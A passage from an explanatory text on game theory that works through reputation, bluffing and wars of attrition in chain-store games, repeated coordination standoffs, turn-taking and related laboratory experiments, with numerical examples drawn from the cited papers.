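1. **Four or more towns left.** The entrant stays out. Had it come in with at least five towns left, even a weak incumbent would certainly have fought, because a concession would expose it and every later entrant would then come in.
2. **Three left.** The entrant comes in, since 10% is below 12.5%. A weak incumbent fights with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 40%. If the incumbent fights, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4 = 25%. If it concedes, its reputation falls to zero for good.
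3. **Two left.** After a fight, the incumbent's reputation exactly equals the threshold of 25%, and the entrant stays out half the time. If it comes in, a weak incumbent again fights with probability 1/3, which would raise its reputation to 50%.
4. **One left.** A weak incumbent concedes.

The probability in the second step must be exactly 1/3. If a weak incumbent always fought there, a fight would leave its reputation at 10%, and the next entrant would come in anyway, so the incumbent would gain nothing by fighting. If a weak incumbent never fought there, a fight would prove that the incumbent was tough, so a weak one would gain by fighting. At 1/3, the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out half the time. The incumbent's half chance of gaining 2 then balances its certain loss of 1.

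A weak incumbent expects to earn 34 from the 17 towns where entrants stay out. It would earn nothing if everyone knew it was weak. Yet its reputation is still only 10% when the 18th entrant arrives. The first 17 entrants believe they are probably facing a bluffer, but they stay out because a bluffer would fight them too.

Even a small chance that the incumbent is tough is enough to produce this result. An entrant comes in only if it expects the incumbent to concede with probability at least 1 − b, so when the incumbent fights a willing entrant, its reputation for toughness rises by a factor of at least 1/b. With b at 1/2, the reputation at least doubles with each such fight, and a reputation of 10% can double at most three times without passing 100%. Only a few entrants will therefore take the risk, however long the series is. If the chance of toughness is one in a thousand, entrants stay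 out as long as more than ten towns remain.

The incumbent's patience also matters. When a is 2, a weak incumbent that values the next town at less than a third of the present one concedes to the first entrant.

Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy, which also makes it more valuable, since an incumbent that concedes once loses all the later benefits of its reputation. They suspect that an analyst could get almost any outcome from such a game by choosing the right small doubt to add, and they note that game theory doesn't help in choosing it. The 10% has to come from evidence about the particular firm.

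### When the opponent has a reputation too

In a second version of the model, the incumbent faces the same entrant repeatedly, and the entrant may also be tough. A tough entrant profits from entering even if the incumbent fights. A weak entrant can imitate a tough one, and a weak incumbent and a weak entrant then fight a war of attrition over which will reveal its weakness first.

Suppose the incumbent and entrant have ten years left, with a = 2 and b = 1/2 per year. While they fight, a weak incumbent loses 1 a year and a weak entrant loses 0.5. With t years left, the incumbent gains 2t if the entrant withdraws, and the entrant gains t/2 if the incumbent concedes. For both to be indifferent between fighting and conceding, the entrant must concede at a rate of 1/(2t) and the incumbent at a rate of 1/t. These rates rise as the end approaches because the prize shrinks, as it did for the ice-cream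 sellers.

The incumbent concedes at twice the entrant's rate, so its reputation grows faster. If both reputations start at 10%, a weak entrant has to make up the difference by sometimes withdrawing at once, and the overall chance that the entrant does so is 68%. If the entrant stays, the fight may last nine years. By then every weak player has given up, so if neither side has conceded with one year left, both must be tough.

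The fight depends on both sides having a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson consider a series of entrants that are all weak or all tough and each play only once. If the first entrant is weak, it nearly always stays out, because it has no reason to take a loss to help later entrants. A company that is often in court should expect less bluffing from someone who will sue only once than from a law firm with a hundred similar clients.

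### How one concession spreads

*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player in two disputes at once. Each player may be stubborn, and a stubborn central player is stubborn in both disputes. Everyone sees every concession. If the central player concedes to one rival, it reveals that it is not stubborn and, as in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, has to give in to the other at once.

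For example, suppose management is dividing 100 with a large union and another 100 with a small one. In each dispute, the side that concedes gets 40 and the other gets 60. The large union is stubborn with probability 18%, management with probability 3% and the small union with probability 2%. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas give these results for ordinary players:

| | Each union sees only its own dispute | Both unions see everything |
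|---|---|---|
| Management concedes at once to the large union | 83% | 50% |
| Management concedes at once to the small union | 0% | 50% |
| Small union concedes at once | 33% | 0% |
| Management's expected payoff | 86.7 | 80 |
| Large union's expected payoff | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Small union's expected payoff | 40 | 50 |

(The first three rows are averages over ordinary and stubborn players.)

The small union gains even though it is the least likely to be stubborn. At first the large union simply waits, so management can hope for a concession only from the small one. If the discount rate is 1% a week, management loses 0.8 for each week it waits, because waiting postpones both settlements, but a concession by the small union still brings in only 20. To keep management indifferent, the small union has to concede at 4% a week instead of the usual 2%, so its reputation for stubbornness grows twice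 as fast as management's. Both reputations must reach the large union's 18% on the same date, which requires management to concede at the start half the time.

These effects appear only when one of the unions has the strongest reputation of all three players. If management had been at least as likely to be stubborn as either union, each dispute would have gone as if it were the only one.

When contests come one after another, the second one's effect on the first depends on whether it can start before the first ends. In the earlier example, A and B are each stubborn with probability 5%, so B concedes at once with probability 0.78. Suppose A will meet another rival afterwards, and stands to gain 10 from that contest if it hasn't conceded to B and nothing if it has.

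- If the second contest starts on a fixed date, A's prize in the first rises from 20 to 30. B's concession rate falls from 0.05 to 0.033 a week, its reputation grows more slowly, and it concedes at once with probability 0.86.
- If the second contest can't start until the first is over, and this delay costs A another 1 a week, A's strength falls to 30/2 = 15. B's concession rate rises to 0.067, and it concedes at once with probability only 0.63.

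Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find the second kind of effect when their central player must finish one dispute before starting the next. Even if all three players are equally likely to be stubborn, the central player may have to concede at the start, and it does worse than in two unconnected disputes. "We can't give in, because others are watching" is therefore a weaker position than it sounds when those others are waiting for their own dispute with the same player.

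### Other ways of looking tough

In these models a player can only fight or concede, but real players also choose how hard to fight. *Repeated Contests with Commitment Types* (Barbieri and Serena, 2025) includes this choice. Players compete for a prize of 1 in each of several periods. The player who makes the greatest effort wins, and effort lowers every player's payoff, whether or not they win. A few players are automatons that always go "all-in" with an effort of 1. Anyone who makes a smaller effort reveals that they are rational and can't hide it afterward.

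With two players, two periods and a 10% chance that each is an automaton, these assumptions imply that a rational player goes all-in about 29% of the time in the first period. Going all-in can't bring a net gain in that period, because the player gives up as much in effort as the prize is worth. But if only one player goes all-in, the other will think there is a 28% chance that this player is an automaton and will compete less hard in the second period. If the player who went all-in is rational, that is worth 0.28 to them.

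If both have gone all-in, neither gains an advantage, and together they have spent 2 on a prize of 1. In longer series, players who still have perfect records may keep going all-in for several periods, each hoping to outlast the others. Barbieri and Serena point out that this war of attrition can end without a winner, because the remaining players may all become too afraid of meeting an automaton and stop in the same period. In an earlier version, *All-in Fighting*, they apply the model to drug gangs, which often lose money during turf wars. A gang may need less violence if it is the only one with a fearsome reputation.

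Public threats work differently because they make it more damaging to back down later. Özyurt (2016), in *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game*, analyses a dispute in which escalating harms a player only if they eventually quit, and the embarrassment of quitting grows with time. Either player can also end the dispute by attacking, at some loss. At the start, a player chooses a *hawkish* stance, which makes the embarrassment grow quickly, or a *dovish* one.

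A hawkish stance brings forward the date at which a player would rather attack than quit, which puts pressure on the opponent. But it also makes waiting worse for a player who may have to quit. The opponent must then concede at a higher rate to keep that player in the dispute, so the opponent's reputation for never quitting grows faster while it holds out. When the two sides are otherwise alike and only one chooses its stance, a hawkish stance is better for that side if z/(1 − z) is less than v/w, where z is the chance that a player is committed never to quit, v is the prize and w is the loss from war.

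If z is 10%, this means choosing the hawkish stance whenever the loss from war would be less than nine times the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the loss from war is 30, and the opponent's embarrassment grows by 1 a week. A player whose own embarrassment grows by 2 a week would attack rather than quit after week 15, and the opponent gives way at once with probability 0.6. Raising the player's rate to 3 a week doesn't change this probability. If the loss from war is 200, the threat to attack is too remote to matter, and the player does best with a dovish stance, the milder the better. The opponent then gives way at once with probability 0.45 if the player's embarrassment grows by 0.5 a week, and 0.68 if it grows by 0.25. A hawkish stance is also a mistake when neither side can attack.

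A player can also pretend to have money, as the poorer players do in *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, which cites unions that advertise large strike funds before wage talks. This pretence works less well in the next contest. A union that has just paid for a three-month strike has shown that it had a large fund, but it may have little left.

### Experiments on reputation for toughness

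Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had Princeton students play the chain-store game for money. Each defender faced either four or eight entrants in turn, and each entrant saw how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. Entrants knew that one defender in three was "committed", with payoffs that made fighting the better choice. An uncommitted defender got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for conceding and 70 for fighting. Fighting an entrant thus earned 90 points less than conceding, while deterring one earned 140 more.

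In theory, an uncommitted defender facing eight entrants should fight any of the first three that enter, so those three should stay out. Later entrants should challenge an unbroken record about 36% of the time, because the defender breaks even on a fight that has a 90/140, or 64%, chance of deterring the next entrant. With only four entrants, the 36% rate should apply from the start.

The players did something else:

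- More than 80% of the first entrants in the four-entrant game challenged, and the rate was about as high in the eight-entrant game.
- Uncommitted defenders fought the first entrant *less* often when they faced eight entrants than when they faced four, by 24 percentage points. After four rounds of practice, those with eight entrants still conceded to the first about half the time.
- From the third entrant onwards, defenders who had never backed down did deter challenges. Those who had backed down faced many more.
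- Many defenders went on fighting until the second-to-last entrant, which was too late to be worthwhile.

Defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that period and more afterwards, so a reputation was worth having. But nearly half the defenders never tried to build one. Some looked only at the current period, and one advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time".

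A taste for fighting can't explain much of this. When Tingley and Walter ran the game with a single entrant, uncommitted defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time. *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) found that weak incumbents in an eight-period game often fought early entrants, even when the experimenters had not created any tough incumbents. Players may have suspected that a few people would fight for the sake of it, and a small suspicion is enough to produce early fighting in Kreps and Wilson's model. But Jung and colleagues also rejected several of the model's detailed predictions.

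I take from these experiments that people read records and respond to them, but that the exact probabilities are unreliable. The weakest prediction was that early defenders would be tougher in a longer series, since doubling the number of entrants had no such effect. Tingley and Walter warn against assuming that political leaders behave like students in a laboratory.

### How to misread a record

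The same fight can mean different things at different times. In the example with 20 towns, entrants would learn nothing from a fight with ten towns left, but a fight with three left would raise the incumbent's reputation from 10% to 25%. A reader of the record therefore needs to know what the player still had to protect at the time. For example, a government that fought its first separatist movement when five others were watching may not fight the last one.

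The cost of fighting also changes. Tingley and Walter define a reputation for resolve as a belief that a player will fight again "given a sufficiently similar situation". The American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its industry around 1900, shows why this condition matters. In *Predation and its rate of return*, Genesove and Mullin compare its prices with its costs and conclude that it waged predatory price wars after two major episodes of entry. The wars strengthened its reputation as a willing predator and, most clearly, let it buy out entrants and small rivals more cheaply. But it fought only when doing so was relatively cheap, so a rival who took the record as a promise to fight at any cost would have overestimated the danger.

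A record can also omit the terms on which a contest ended. Suppose B concedes after A secretly pays it 8. Later opponents will think that A outlasted B, when in fact A gave up nearly half its prize. Outsiders can also underestimate the winner if they learn that two parties have settled but not which one conceded. Suppose A's reputation is 10% and outsiders think that either side was equally likely to give way. A stubborn A could have settled only if B conceded, so the news halves A's reputation to 5%, even if B did concede. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that this loss of reputation can force the central player to concede in its other dispute as soon as the news arrives. A player that has won without paying its opponent should therefore avoid a confidential settlement if it expects to face more opponents.

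Finally, an opponent may see through a bluff and still be right to give way, as the first 17 entrants do in the example with 20 towns. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with a stronger version of this point, that the incumbent may still fight even if every entrant *knows* it is weak, as long as the entrants aren't sure that the others know. A challenger who has spotted a bluff therefore still has to consider how much the bluffer would lose by being exposed now. The bluffer may well fight if many opponents are still to come, but will probably concede if only one or two are left.

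## Analysing a standoff inside a repeated game

A player who gives way in one round of a repeated game can refuse in a later one, so to predict who will concede first, an analyst has to know what both players expect to happen afterwards.

Two firms, North and South, make products that work together only if both use the same technical standard. Each week, both firms choose either North's standard or South's at the same time. If they choose the same standard, the firm that owns it earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they choose different standards, neither earns anything. This game is called the battle of the sexes, and the firms clash when each insists on its own standard.

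### When the first to yield yields for ever

Suppose yielding is permanent, perhaps because the firm that yields scraps the tools for its own standard. At a discount rate of r a week, an income of 1 a week forever is worth 1/r today, and an income of 2 a week forever is worth 2/r.

1. The prize is 2/r − 1/r = 1/r.
2. The firms pay nothing out of pocket while they clash, so the delay cost is only the postponed settlement, which is r × 1/r = 1 a week.
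3. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm's concession rate is the other's delay cost divided by the other's prize. That is 1 ÷ (1/r) = r.

Each firm's concession rate therefore equals the discount rate. If that rate is 1% a week, the firms' combined concession rate is 2% a week, and the standoff lasts 50 weeks on average. If the firms are ten times as patient, with a discount rate of 0.1% a week, it lasts 500 weeks on average.

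Each firm is willing to yield at the start, so its expected payoff equals what it would get by yielding immediately, which is equivalent to 1 a week for ever. If the firms had taken turns from the first week, each would have averaged 1.5. By fighting, they lose a third of the 3 a week that they could have shared. This fraction is the same at every discount rate, because more patient firms fight for longer but mind each week less.

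### Why the folk theorem leaves the outcome open

These results depend on yielding being permanent. If South can go back to its own standard next week, the folk theorem applies. Each firm can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 a week by choosing its own standard with probability 1/3 each week. If the firms are patient enough, nearly any feasible pair of averages above 2/3 can arise in equilibrium. Either firm may win every week, or they may alternate.

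The firms may also clash for a while for no reason. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 a week and both firms expect to clash for three weeks and then take turns yielding. Both also expect that a firm that yields early will have to keep yielding for ever. Following the plan is worth at least 1.07 a week to each firm, counting the three lost weeks, while yielding early is worth only 1 a week. So neither yields early, and the plan is subgame perfect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same threat can support a pointless clash of 40 weeks.

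The firms in this example know each other's payoffs exactly, and nobody is trying to look tough. An observer could easily mistake a three-week clash followed by years of alternation for a power struggle that ended in compromise.

### How stubborn types make yielding permanent

A small doubt about each player can remove most of these equilibria. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Reputation with Long Run Players*, study two equally patient players who repeat one stage game and see all past moves. Each may be a *Stackelberg type*, a stubborn type that always follows the plan the player would publicly commit to beforehand if it could. North's Stackelberg type always insists on North's standard.

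Suppose first that only North might be stubborn. South loses money by resisting, so it resists only while it thinks North is fairly likely to give way soon. As in the chain-store game, North's reputation jumps each time it fights on when it might have given way, and this can happen only a limited number of times. If the firms are very patient, the weeks North loses in the meantime hardly matter. North can therefore count on nearly 2 a week by imitating the stubborn type, and South gets about 1. This holds even though South, unlike the chain store's entrants, plays for ever and is as patient as North.

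Now suppose either firm might be stubborn. The first to yield proves that it is ordinary, while its rival may still be stubborn. From then on the firms are in the one-sided situation, so the firm that yielded keeps getting about 1 and its rival about 2. The first calculation assumed that yielding was permanent, but here its permanence follows from what the firms believe about each other. The result would be the same even if South kept all the tools for its own standard.

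Atakan and Ekmekci prove that as the time between rounds shrinks to zero, play in every equilibrium approaches play in a single continuous-time war of attrition. In the battle of the sexes, each firm's concession rate is again r. If North has a 5% chance of being stubborn and South has a 1% chance, South yields at once with probability 80%. North's expected payoff is then 1.8 a week and South's is 1. If the two chances are equal, neither firm yields at the start and both have an expected payoff of 1, as they did when we assumed that yielding was permanent.

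A stubborn player sometimes has to punish as well as insist. In one of Atakan and Ekmekci's examples, player 1 makes an offer each round. If player 2 accepts it honestly, player 1 earns 3 and player 2 earns 1, but player 2 can cheat and earn 2 while player 1 gets nothing. A stubborn player 1 responds to cheating by making no offer for two rounds, which leaves both with nothing in those rounds. Player 2 then earns 2 over three rounds by cheating and 3 by being honest. With only one round of punishment, player 2 would earn 2 over two rounds either way, so it would have no reason to prefer honesty.

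Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, finds that in the repeated battle of the sexes, a slight chance that one player can make only one move eliminates the pure equilibria and reduces efficiency. In games where the players want the same outcome, the same kind of uncertainty helps them coordinate.

### What the result requires

Atakan and Ekmekci's theorem covers a limited class of games, and several common standoffs fall outside it.

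- **Moves within a round.** One player must move first, and the other must see that move before replying. North and South would qualify if North announced its standard every Monday and South replied on Tuesday.
- **The value of commitment.** A player that could commit itself must be able to get the highest payoff that is compatible with the other player getting at least its security level, the worst that an opponent can force on it.
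- **Other stubborn types.** The two-sided result allows only ordinary players and Stackelberg types. The one-sided result allows others if they are very rare or if their behaviour gives them away. It can fail if South fears a North that behaves just like the Stackelberg type while South resists, but punishes South for ever once it gives in.
- **A real conflict.** Insisting must not be the best reply to insisting, or the players would have nothing to fight about. The published version, Atakan and Ekmekci (2013), in *A two-sided reputation result with long-run players*, states that if the two players have a common interest, their payoffs approach the highest possible ones instead.

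Results by Cripps and Thomas (1997) show why the requirement about moves within a round is there. Atakan and Ekmekci illustrate the problem with the example of a joint project. Both players earn 1 in any round in which player 2 joins and player 1 works, and nothing or almost nothing otherwise. Player 1 may be a stubborn type that always works, which should reassure player 2.

If the two choose simultaneously, however, there are equilibria in which player 2 stays out for a very long time. Player 2 fears that player 1 will be shirking on the day it joins. Shirking would prove that player 1 is ordinary, and the players would then move to an equilibrium that is worth almost nothing to player 2. Player 1 is willing to shirk occasionally because it expects player 2 to stay out anyway, so shirking loses it nothing. Because player 1 shirks so rarely, each day of work adds little to its reputation,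 so the wait can be very long.

If player 1 could see player 2 join before choosing, it would lose a payoff of 1 and its reputation by shirking. Player 1 would therefore work, player 2 would know this, and the arrangement would collapse.

The theorem does hold with simultaneous moves if the players' interests are *strictly conflicting*, meaning that the best reply to a stubborn opponent gives that opponent its highest payoff and leaves the player who yields with no more than its security level. Simultaneous battle of the sexes does not meet this condition, because South gets 1 by yielding and North could hold it to 2/3 by randomising. Chicken and the volunteer's dilemma do, at least with the payoffs used earlier. In chicken, a driver who swerves gets 2, and the other driver could not force that payoff any lower. An analyst should therefore compare the payoff from yielding with the worst the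 other side could impose. If yielding gives more than that and the two sides move simultaneously, a reputation for stubbornness may not decide the outcome.

Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, recover a one-sided result for some other simultaneous games, in which player 1 observes player 2's actions only imperfectly.

### A job that each wants the other to do

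Stubborn types follow a fixed plan by assumption. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, replace them with players who have their own reasons for never giving in. Two players each own one unit of a private good. In every round, each player either keeps the unit or contributes it to a public good, which needs only one contribution and is worth 1 to each of them. In an example they take from Fudenberg and Tirole, one of two members of a university department must spend time on a committee.

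A normal player values its own unit at less than 1, say 0.5, so it would rather contribute than see the public good disappear. A greedy player values its unit at more than 2, say 100, and would rather keep it whatever happens. Nobody else can see which kind a player is. Payoffs per round to a normal player are:

| | Other contributes | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 1 | 1 |
| **Keeps** | 1.5 | 0.5 |

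Suppose each player is greedy with probability 10% and cares only about their average payoff over an infinite future, with no discounting. Then the game has no equilibrium. To prove this, Forges and Salomon first show that any equilibrium would give the same payoffs as one in which both players reveal their types at the start and then keep to an agreement. They then derive a contradiction from what those agreements would have to contain.

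1. A greedy player can get 100 by keeping its unit, so it will almost never contribute. A normal player can get 1 by always contributing, so it won't accept less. If a normal player meets a greedy one, the agreement must therefore have the normal player contribute at least 98% of the time.
2. A normal player could pretend to be greedy. If the other player is normal, the pretender gets almost 1.5 a round. If the other turns out to be greedy, the pretender can start contributing and still get 1.
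3. To make honesty worthwhile, an agreement between two normal players would have to give each of them nearly 1.5, or about 2.9 in total.
4. Two normal players can't get more than 2.5 between them.

When neither player discounts future payoffs, a player loses nothing by waiting. A normal player always does better by waiting a little longer for the other to give in, so it has no best time to stop.

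With any discounting, waiting lowers a player's payoff, and equilibria exist. Forges and Salomon construct some in which the normal players fight a war of attrition. One player may give in only in even rounds and the other only in odd rounds, while greedy players never give in. Whoever gives in first contributes in most rounds from then on. As the players become more patient, the fight takes more rounds but each round matters less, and their payoffs converge. If the first player is greedy with probability 10% and the second with probability 4%, a normal second player expects a payoff of 1 per round in the limit. The overall chance that the second player gives in at once is 60%, so a normal first player expects 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3.

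These are the payoffs that Atakan and Ekmekci's theorem would give. But greedy players can choose to be slightly generous to someone who has given in. A player that values its unit at 4 can contribute in up to a quarter of the rounds and still be no worse off than if nobody ever contributed. If the winner contributes in a fifth of the rounds, a normal player that gives in gets 1.1 instead of 1, and the prize falls from 0.5 to 0.3 a round. Each normal player's concession rate then doubles from r to 2r. Each level of generosity gives a different equilibrium, so there is no longer a single prediction once the obstinate players can choose that level.

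The example also shows that it isn't safe to leave out the discount rate just because the players are patient. The game has an equilibrium when they are very patient but none when they don't discount at all.

### What turn-taking does to the prize

Return to North and South, and suppose both expect that the first firm to yield will take the worse outcome this week, the better one next week, and so on. With a discount factor d, the firm that yields averages (1 + 2d)/(1 + d) a week and its rival averages (2 + d)/(1 + d). The prize is the difference:

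(1 − d)/(1 + d).

At d = 0.9 this is 0.05 a week, compared with 1 when yielding is permanent.

Holding out then has almost no point. A firm that yields today earns 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. If it holds out today and its rival yields next week, it earns 0, 2, 1, 2 and so on. The two streams differ only in the first week, so waiting costs the firm 1 and gains it nothing, even if it is certain that its rival will yield next week. When yielding is permanent, the same certainty makes waiting very attractive, because 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on is worth 18 in total, while 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on is worth only 10.

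The firms may still fail to match at first because they choose simultaneously and both may yield. The table gives the symmetric equilibrium for three expectations about what follows the first match, with d = 0.9.

| After the first match, the firm that yielded gets | Chance that each yields in a given week | Average weeks until the first match | Each firm expects, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ever | 9% | 6.1 | 0.99 |
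| 2 in every third week | 22% | 2.9 | 1.26 |
| 2 in every second week | 45% | 2.0 | 1.36 |

If the firm that yields gets even a modest share of the good weeks, the average wait falls by more than half. A more unequal split leaves the loser with less, and it also prolongs the standoff because both firms fight longer to avoid being the loser.

Alternation also requires each firm to accept 1 when its turn comes. In the battle of the sexes, this takes no threat, because if North is going to insist, South gets 1 by yielding and 0 by refusing. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, by Amir, Liu and colleagues, gives a similar result for jobs that need one volunteer, where even very impatient players can sustain cooperation. Players have to be most patient when the job needs two volunteers. Lau and Mui (2003), in *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal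 Asymmetry*, study a wider class of games, including some in which the player whose turn it is to accept the lower payoff would gain by defecting.

The danger is that North might take a refusal as a sign that South is stubborn. Suppose South refuses on its bad week and North responds by giving in for good. South then gets 0 followed by 2 for ever, which is worth 18, whereas keeping to the rota is worth 14.7. If North instead insists that South take the missed turn the following week, South ends up worse off than if it had kept to the rota. Refusing is worthwhile if South thinks there is more than a 31% chance that North will give in for good. Two players who have alternated for years and see each other as ordinary people are therefore much safer than two who met last month.

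### Why equal players should want equality

When nothing distinguishes the players, neither can simply announce that it will go second. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, assumes that they must use the same strategy and can treat each other differently only once their moves happen to differ. They then need a rule for what to do next. Under the *bourgeois* convention they repeat those moves, so whoever got 2 gets it again, while under the *egalitarian* convention they swap.

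Bhaskar's simplest case has only two rounds. With payoffs of 2 and 1, no discounting, and ordinary randomisation in the second round if the first has failed, the two conventions compare as follows:

- Under the bourgeois convention, the first match is worth 4 in total to one player and 2 to the other. Both insist with probability 71%, they match in the first round 41% of the time, and each expects 1.62 over the two rounds.
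- Under the egalitarian convention, the first match is worth 3 to both. Each insists with probability 50%, they match half the time, and each expects 1.83.

If the players met for only one round, they would match 44% of the time. The prospect of keeping the better role therefore makes an early match less likely.

Some conflict of interest helps the players pick a rule. If each player got the same payoff from both outcomes, repeating the match and swapping would be equally good, and neither of two strangers could know which rule the other had in mind. Even a slight conflict makes swapping better for both. *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) shows that efficient symmetric equilibria must be egalitarian, in Chicken-like games as well as the battle of the sexes.

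Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) prove in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* that the loss under an unequal rule stays well above zero however patient the players are, as it did for North and South when yielding was permanent. A delay of a given length hardly hurts very patient players, but an unequal future makes each player more determined to avoid the worse role, and the longer delay that results offsets their greater patience.

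Simple alternation still gives a small advantage to whoever starts on the good turn, worth 0.53 in total when d = 0.9. Kuzmics and colleagues identify a fairer sequence, which begins 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 for one player. It always gives the next good turn to the player who is behind, which reduces the advantage to 0.003. But players have to count back to the beginning to know whose turn it is, whereas with alternation they only have to remember who went last. In their laboratory experiments with two and three players, participants overwhelmingly used simple rotation. Before the rotation began, they chose between insisting and yielding with roughly equal probability, as they should if they expected equal treatment afterwards.

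### Stubborn players who insist on taking turns

The two lines of theory seem to conflict. Symmetric players should alternate, but if each may be stubborn, a player who agrees to alternate reveals that it isn't stubborn, and its rival can exploit this. A war of attrition should follow.

The conflict comes partly from assuming that every stubborn player wants everything. Suppose instead that North may be a stubborn type that insists on alternating, while South may be one that insists on its own standard every week. Suppose also that a firm that reveals itself as ordinary must accept its rival's demand, as in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model. Finally, suppose rounds are short enough that alternating gives each firm 1.5.

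1. South gets 1.5 by conceding and 2 by winning. To keep South indifferent, North must concede at a rate of 1.5r/0.5 = 3r.
2. North gets 1 by conceding and 1.5 by winning. To keep North indifferent, South must concede at a rate of 1r/0.5 = 2r.
3. North's reputation therefore grows half as fast again as South's. If each is stubborn with probability 1%, South gives up its larger demand at the start with probability 78%.

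A player known for refusing anything less than equal treatment is in a stronger position than one known for refusing to share. This holds only if the rival thinks such a player could exist. Atakan and Ekmekci report a more general result by Abreu and Pearce (2007), in which stubborn players may make many different demands and payoffs approach a standard bargaining solution. That result assumes that players can sign binding contracts and that stubborn types announce their demands truthfully at the start. Without those assumptions, the rival may see an offer to take turns as a principled demand or as the first sign of weakness, and the theory does not predict which.

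### The longer the deal, the longer the fight over it

Economists and political scientists often treat a long future as good for cooperation, because a player that cheats has more to lose. Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future also makes cooperation harder for states. They first have to settle which agreement to make, and each has more reason to hold out for better terms if the agreement will bind them for a long time. Fearon models this bargaining as a war of attrition and the enforcement that follows as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

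Patience makes cooperation easier to enforce but prolongs the bargaining stage, as it did for North and South. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, players who would stop cooperating forever after one betrayal can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

A deal's duration has a similar effect. Suppose a concession binds North or South for a fixed number of weeks, after which they fight over the standard again. At a discount rate of 1% a week, the average fight lasts about 5 weeks if the deal lasts 10 weeks, 20 weeks if it lasts a year, and 50 weeks if it is permanent. Shorter deals bring no overall gain because the firms fight more often, and each still expects the equivalent of 1 a week. Turn-taking does better because the firms already know who gets the next turn. A treaty that expires every year without settling who gives way next time therefore leads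 to frequent fights without the benefit of turn-taking.

The argument should apply less well where states can revise an agreement or pay each other for concessions. On Fearon's account, governments in a long stalemate may be holding out because they expect the agreement to last, so the stalemate does not show that they place little value on cooperation.

### Turn-taking in the laboratory

In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, Kloosterman and Mago (2023) test whether repetition helps pairs of players take turns at a job that only one of them needs to do. They compare three treatments. Volunteering costs both players the same in the first, always costs one particular player more in the second, and costs a randomly chosen player more in the third.

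To see why these treatments differ, suppose the job is worth 3 to each player in each round and costs 1 at the low rate and 2 at the high rate. If the same player always has the low cost, total cost is lowest when that player does every job, but that player then gets 2 a round while the other gets 3. Taking turns gives them 2.5 and 2 respectively. The low-cost player prefers taking turns, the high-cost player prefers the first plan, and neither plan is obviously the natural one. If the costs are instead assigned at random each round, whoever has the low cost can volunteer. This keeps total cost lowest and gives both players an average of 2.5.

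With equal costs, most pairs took turns, as the theory of symmetric play predicts. With unequal costs, the low-cost player was more likely to volunteer. When the inequality was permanent, behaviour varied markedly between pairs. Kloosterman and Mago had predicted that players in the random treatment would use the costs to coordinate turn-taking perfectly, but they didn't. One possible reason is that the low cost sometimes falls on the player who volunteered last time, when alternating would require the other player to volunteer.

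Larger groups behave similarly. *Path of intertemporal cooperation and limits to turn-taking behavior* (2019) covers groups in which only some members need to contribute in each round. Members took turns perfectly only when they all had the same cost, and they seldom took turns when doing so was inefficient.

*Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* describes an experiment in which participants played each repeated game with a new partner. They often took turns, whether the conflict between them was mild or severe, and those who had taken turns successfully with one partner went on to teach the next. This suggests that turn-taking is partly a learned skill that people carry from one relationship to another, a factor the equilibrium calculations leave out.

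Turn-taking doesn't always develop, even with plenty of time. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, pairs of participants chose between two routes over 300 rounds, and both could do well by alternating. Lasting cooperation never emerged in 7 of the 24 pairs, and one successful pair needed more than 200 rounds. These participants had real money at stake and no stubborn type to fear, so some clashes in repeated disputes may happen only because the players haven't thought of taking turns.

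### Clash, lasting submission or alternation

A long clash is most likely when both sides expect the first concession to set the pattern for years, and each puts about the same odds on the other being stubborn. It lasts longer when the sides are patient. A union and an employer negotiating the first contract at a new plant fit this description, because each expects later contracts to start from the terms of the first.

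One side tends to keep yielding if it has already shown that it will yield and its opponent hasn't. A clear difference in how stubborn the two sides seem has the same effect even before anyone concedes. A lasting difference in how much each side loses by yielding is a weaker guide to who will give way. If A and B met once a month with their usual prizes of 20 and 10, and B always conceded at once, they would gain 20 a month between them. Taking turns would bring them only 15 on average, but B would get 5 of that instead of nothing, so B has good reason to demand its turn unless A pays it to stay quiet. The mixed behaviour of Kloosterman and Mago's unequal pairs is what one would expect from these incentives.

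Taking turns to give way requires roughly equal stakes, frequent rounds and concessions that the players can reverse. It also helps if both players have taken turns before and neither would treat a single refusal as proof that the other will never yield again. Two drivers who meet every morning at a one-lane bridge satisfy nearly all of these conditions. Two parties in a legislature that fight over a budget once a year satisfy far fewer, because rounds are so infrequent that the party that gives way may be out of office before its next turn to win.

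The analyst often can't tell from the first concession whether one side has submitted for good or the two sides will alternate, because both patterns begin with one side giving way. The next round is more informative. If South yielded last week but insists this week, and North gives way without a fight, they have probably begun to alternate. If both insist, South has not accepted the pattern its first concession was supposed to set, and the analyst should go back to estimating how long each side can hold out.

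## Analysing a standoff with more than two players

Ten colleagues want to hold a conference, but nothing can start until one of them agrees to organise it, and each hopes that another will. Volunteering is the concession in this war of attrition, and a single concession ends it for everyone. The prize for the others is avoiding the burden of organising the conference. Suppose this burden is 10 for each colleague, and each loses 1 for every week without a volunteer.

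### How long a group waits

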